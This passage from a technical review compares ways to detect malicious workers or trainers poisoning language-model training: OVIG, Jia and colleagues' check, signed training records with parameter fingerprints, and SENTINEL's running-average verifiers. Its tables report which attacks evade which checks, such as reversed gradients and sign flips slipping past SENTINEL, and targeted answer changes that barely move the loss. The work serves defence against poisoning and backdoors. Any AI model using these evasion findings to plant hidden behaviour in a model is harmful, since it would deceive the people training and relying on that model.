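The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. The attacker knows the checking method and uses the largest λ that passes the check. Su and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps on a 4-billion-parameter language model and counted how often it changed a correct answer to the chosen wrong one. They tested OVIG, Jia and colleagues' method, a check that compares the length of the difference between two sets of parameters, and a check that looks for signs that the model has memorised its recent training data.

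| What the check compares | Largest λ that passes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of memorised data | About 1 | 86% |
| Behaviour of the models (Jia and colleagues) | About 0.1 | 64% |
| Length of the difference in parameters | About 0.0001 | 0% |
| Percentiles of gradient differences (Su and colleagues) | About 0.000001 | 0% |

The attack succeeded 86% of the time with or without the memorisation check. With OVIG, a million steps at the largest permitted strength would add up to only about one full-strength malicious gradient.

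The results in the third row depend heavily on the number of steps between saved states, because honest copies drift further apart over longer intervals, so the tolerance must be larger. With 2,000 steps per interval, the attack succeeded every time against the check on parameter length but still never succeeded against OVIG.

These tests favour the attacker in one respect. Su and colleagues chose answers that the model only narrowly preferred to the alternative, so a small manipulation could change them. The tests also applied Jia and colleagues' method beyond its intended use. Jia and colleagues had tested it on classifiers and written that generative models would need a different measure of distance.

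### A record made during training

A client can also ask for evidence from the machine that does the training. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's software produces a signed record of every update, with a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model before and after. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates and compares the results. Because the same machine repeats the work, the method avoids most of the rounding problem.

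Without the fingerprints, a trainer could perform honest updates and secretly swap in a different model between them. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next. The software computes each fingerprint by multiplying the parameters by fixed random directions. For example, if a model has two parameters and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), raising the first parameter by 1 changes the fingerprint by 0.6. To hide this, the trainer would also have to lower the second parameter by 0.75. In a large model, hiding even a small change means adjusting many parameters at once, which makes it harder to give the model a particular new behaviour. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint, the software detected every attempt shown in their plots.

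The record increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs. By repeating 1% of updates, the software detected with near certainty the amounts of false data that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. It would miss a single false update 99% of the time, but if there were 500, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1%.

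A malicious trainer controls the machine on which this software runs. Liu and Sharma therefore put its most important part in an obfuscated program, which they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate. A trainer who could do either would be able to sign a false record. Liu and Sharma designed the method mainly to let researchers prove how they trained a published model. In open training, every stranger's machine would need to run such a program.

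### Running averages instead of copies

*SENTINEL* argues against repeating any work. A 2024 proposal by Lu and colleagues gives every worker a partner that repeats its calculations, so in a network of 320 workers, 160 would only check the others. *SENTINEL* puts training speed at 6,483 units of text per second with partners and 12,966 without. These figures illustrate the argument and do not come from a direct test of both systems.

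SENTINEL places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through them. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage have sent. For activations, it updates the average after each round:

new average = 0.9 · old average + 0.1 · mean of this round's activations.

The verifier then measures how far each worker's message is from the average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. If a measurement falls well outside the normal range of the last 100 steps, the verifier records a violation. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if the deviation is more than 100 times the limit. It removes one violation if the worker behaves normally for 100 steps. It also warns the verifiers at later stages, so that they don't blame honest workers for errors those workers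 received.

The running average matters because attackers can shift the mean of a single round. When the researchers compared messages with only the current round's mean, about three out of four banned workers were honest.

Without an attack, the model in the main test reached a loss of 3.82. These are some of the results under attack:

| What malicious workers sent | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without checks |
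|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with noise modelled on ALIE | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the most destructive attacks quickly, many of them within about six steps. Its results were less consistent in larger tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 60% of the workers it banned were honest.

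### What the organiser still has to control

SENTINEL needs a period of honest training to learn what normal messages look like, which in most tests lasted 1,000 of 5,000 steps. According to *SENTINEL*, organisers commonly start training on machines they control and admit the public once training is stable. In its example, the organiser first trains a 40-stage model on 40 of its own machines and later adds 280 public workers. The original 40 machines stay in the run, partly because volunteers may leave without warning.

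The organiser also has to control the verifiers and trust the workers in the first and last stages, which handle the training data and calculate the loss. The verifiers can run on ordinary processors, which by the paper's figures cost $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU. In a trial on the SWARM system, 32 verifying machines served 128 workers, which would add about 3% to the cost at those prices.

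That trial ran on rented cloud machines, with the researchers playing the attackers. It tested the software over a real network, but not against strangers with money at stake. SENTINEL is also weaker against coordinated attacks. It remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time, but beyond that it accused many more honest workers.

### Errors that look normal

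The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of statistical checks. SENTINEL probably missed the reversed gradients because −0.3 is no more unusual than 0.3 if honest gradient values are spread evenly around zero. A second worker with the same data and the same version of the stage would return 0.3, making the mismatch obvious.

*SENTINEL* argues that the attacks it misses do little damage. Its theorem limits how far undetected errors can move the final model from the best solution, in proportion to the verifier's limits, and the loss in its tests rose by at most 0.17. But a small rise in the loss doesn't rule out a targeted change. Su and colleagues' attack changed all ten of the answers it targeted in an image classifier, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. *SENTINEL* lists backdoors as a separate threat that it does not cover.

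The paper also rejects random spot checks, because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, before a check is likely to find them. Running averages are best at catching these fast attacks. Subtle attacks usually have to continue for longer, so spot checks have more time to find them. An organiser could therefore use both methods. In the example with 320 workers, the organiser's 40 machines form one complete copy of the model and the public workers form seven. If the 40 machines only repeated public work, they could check one batch in seven.
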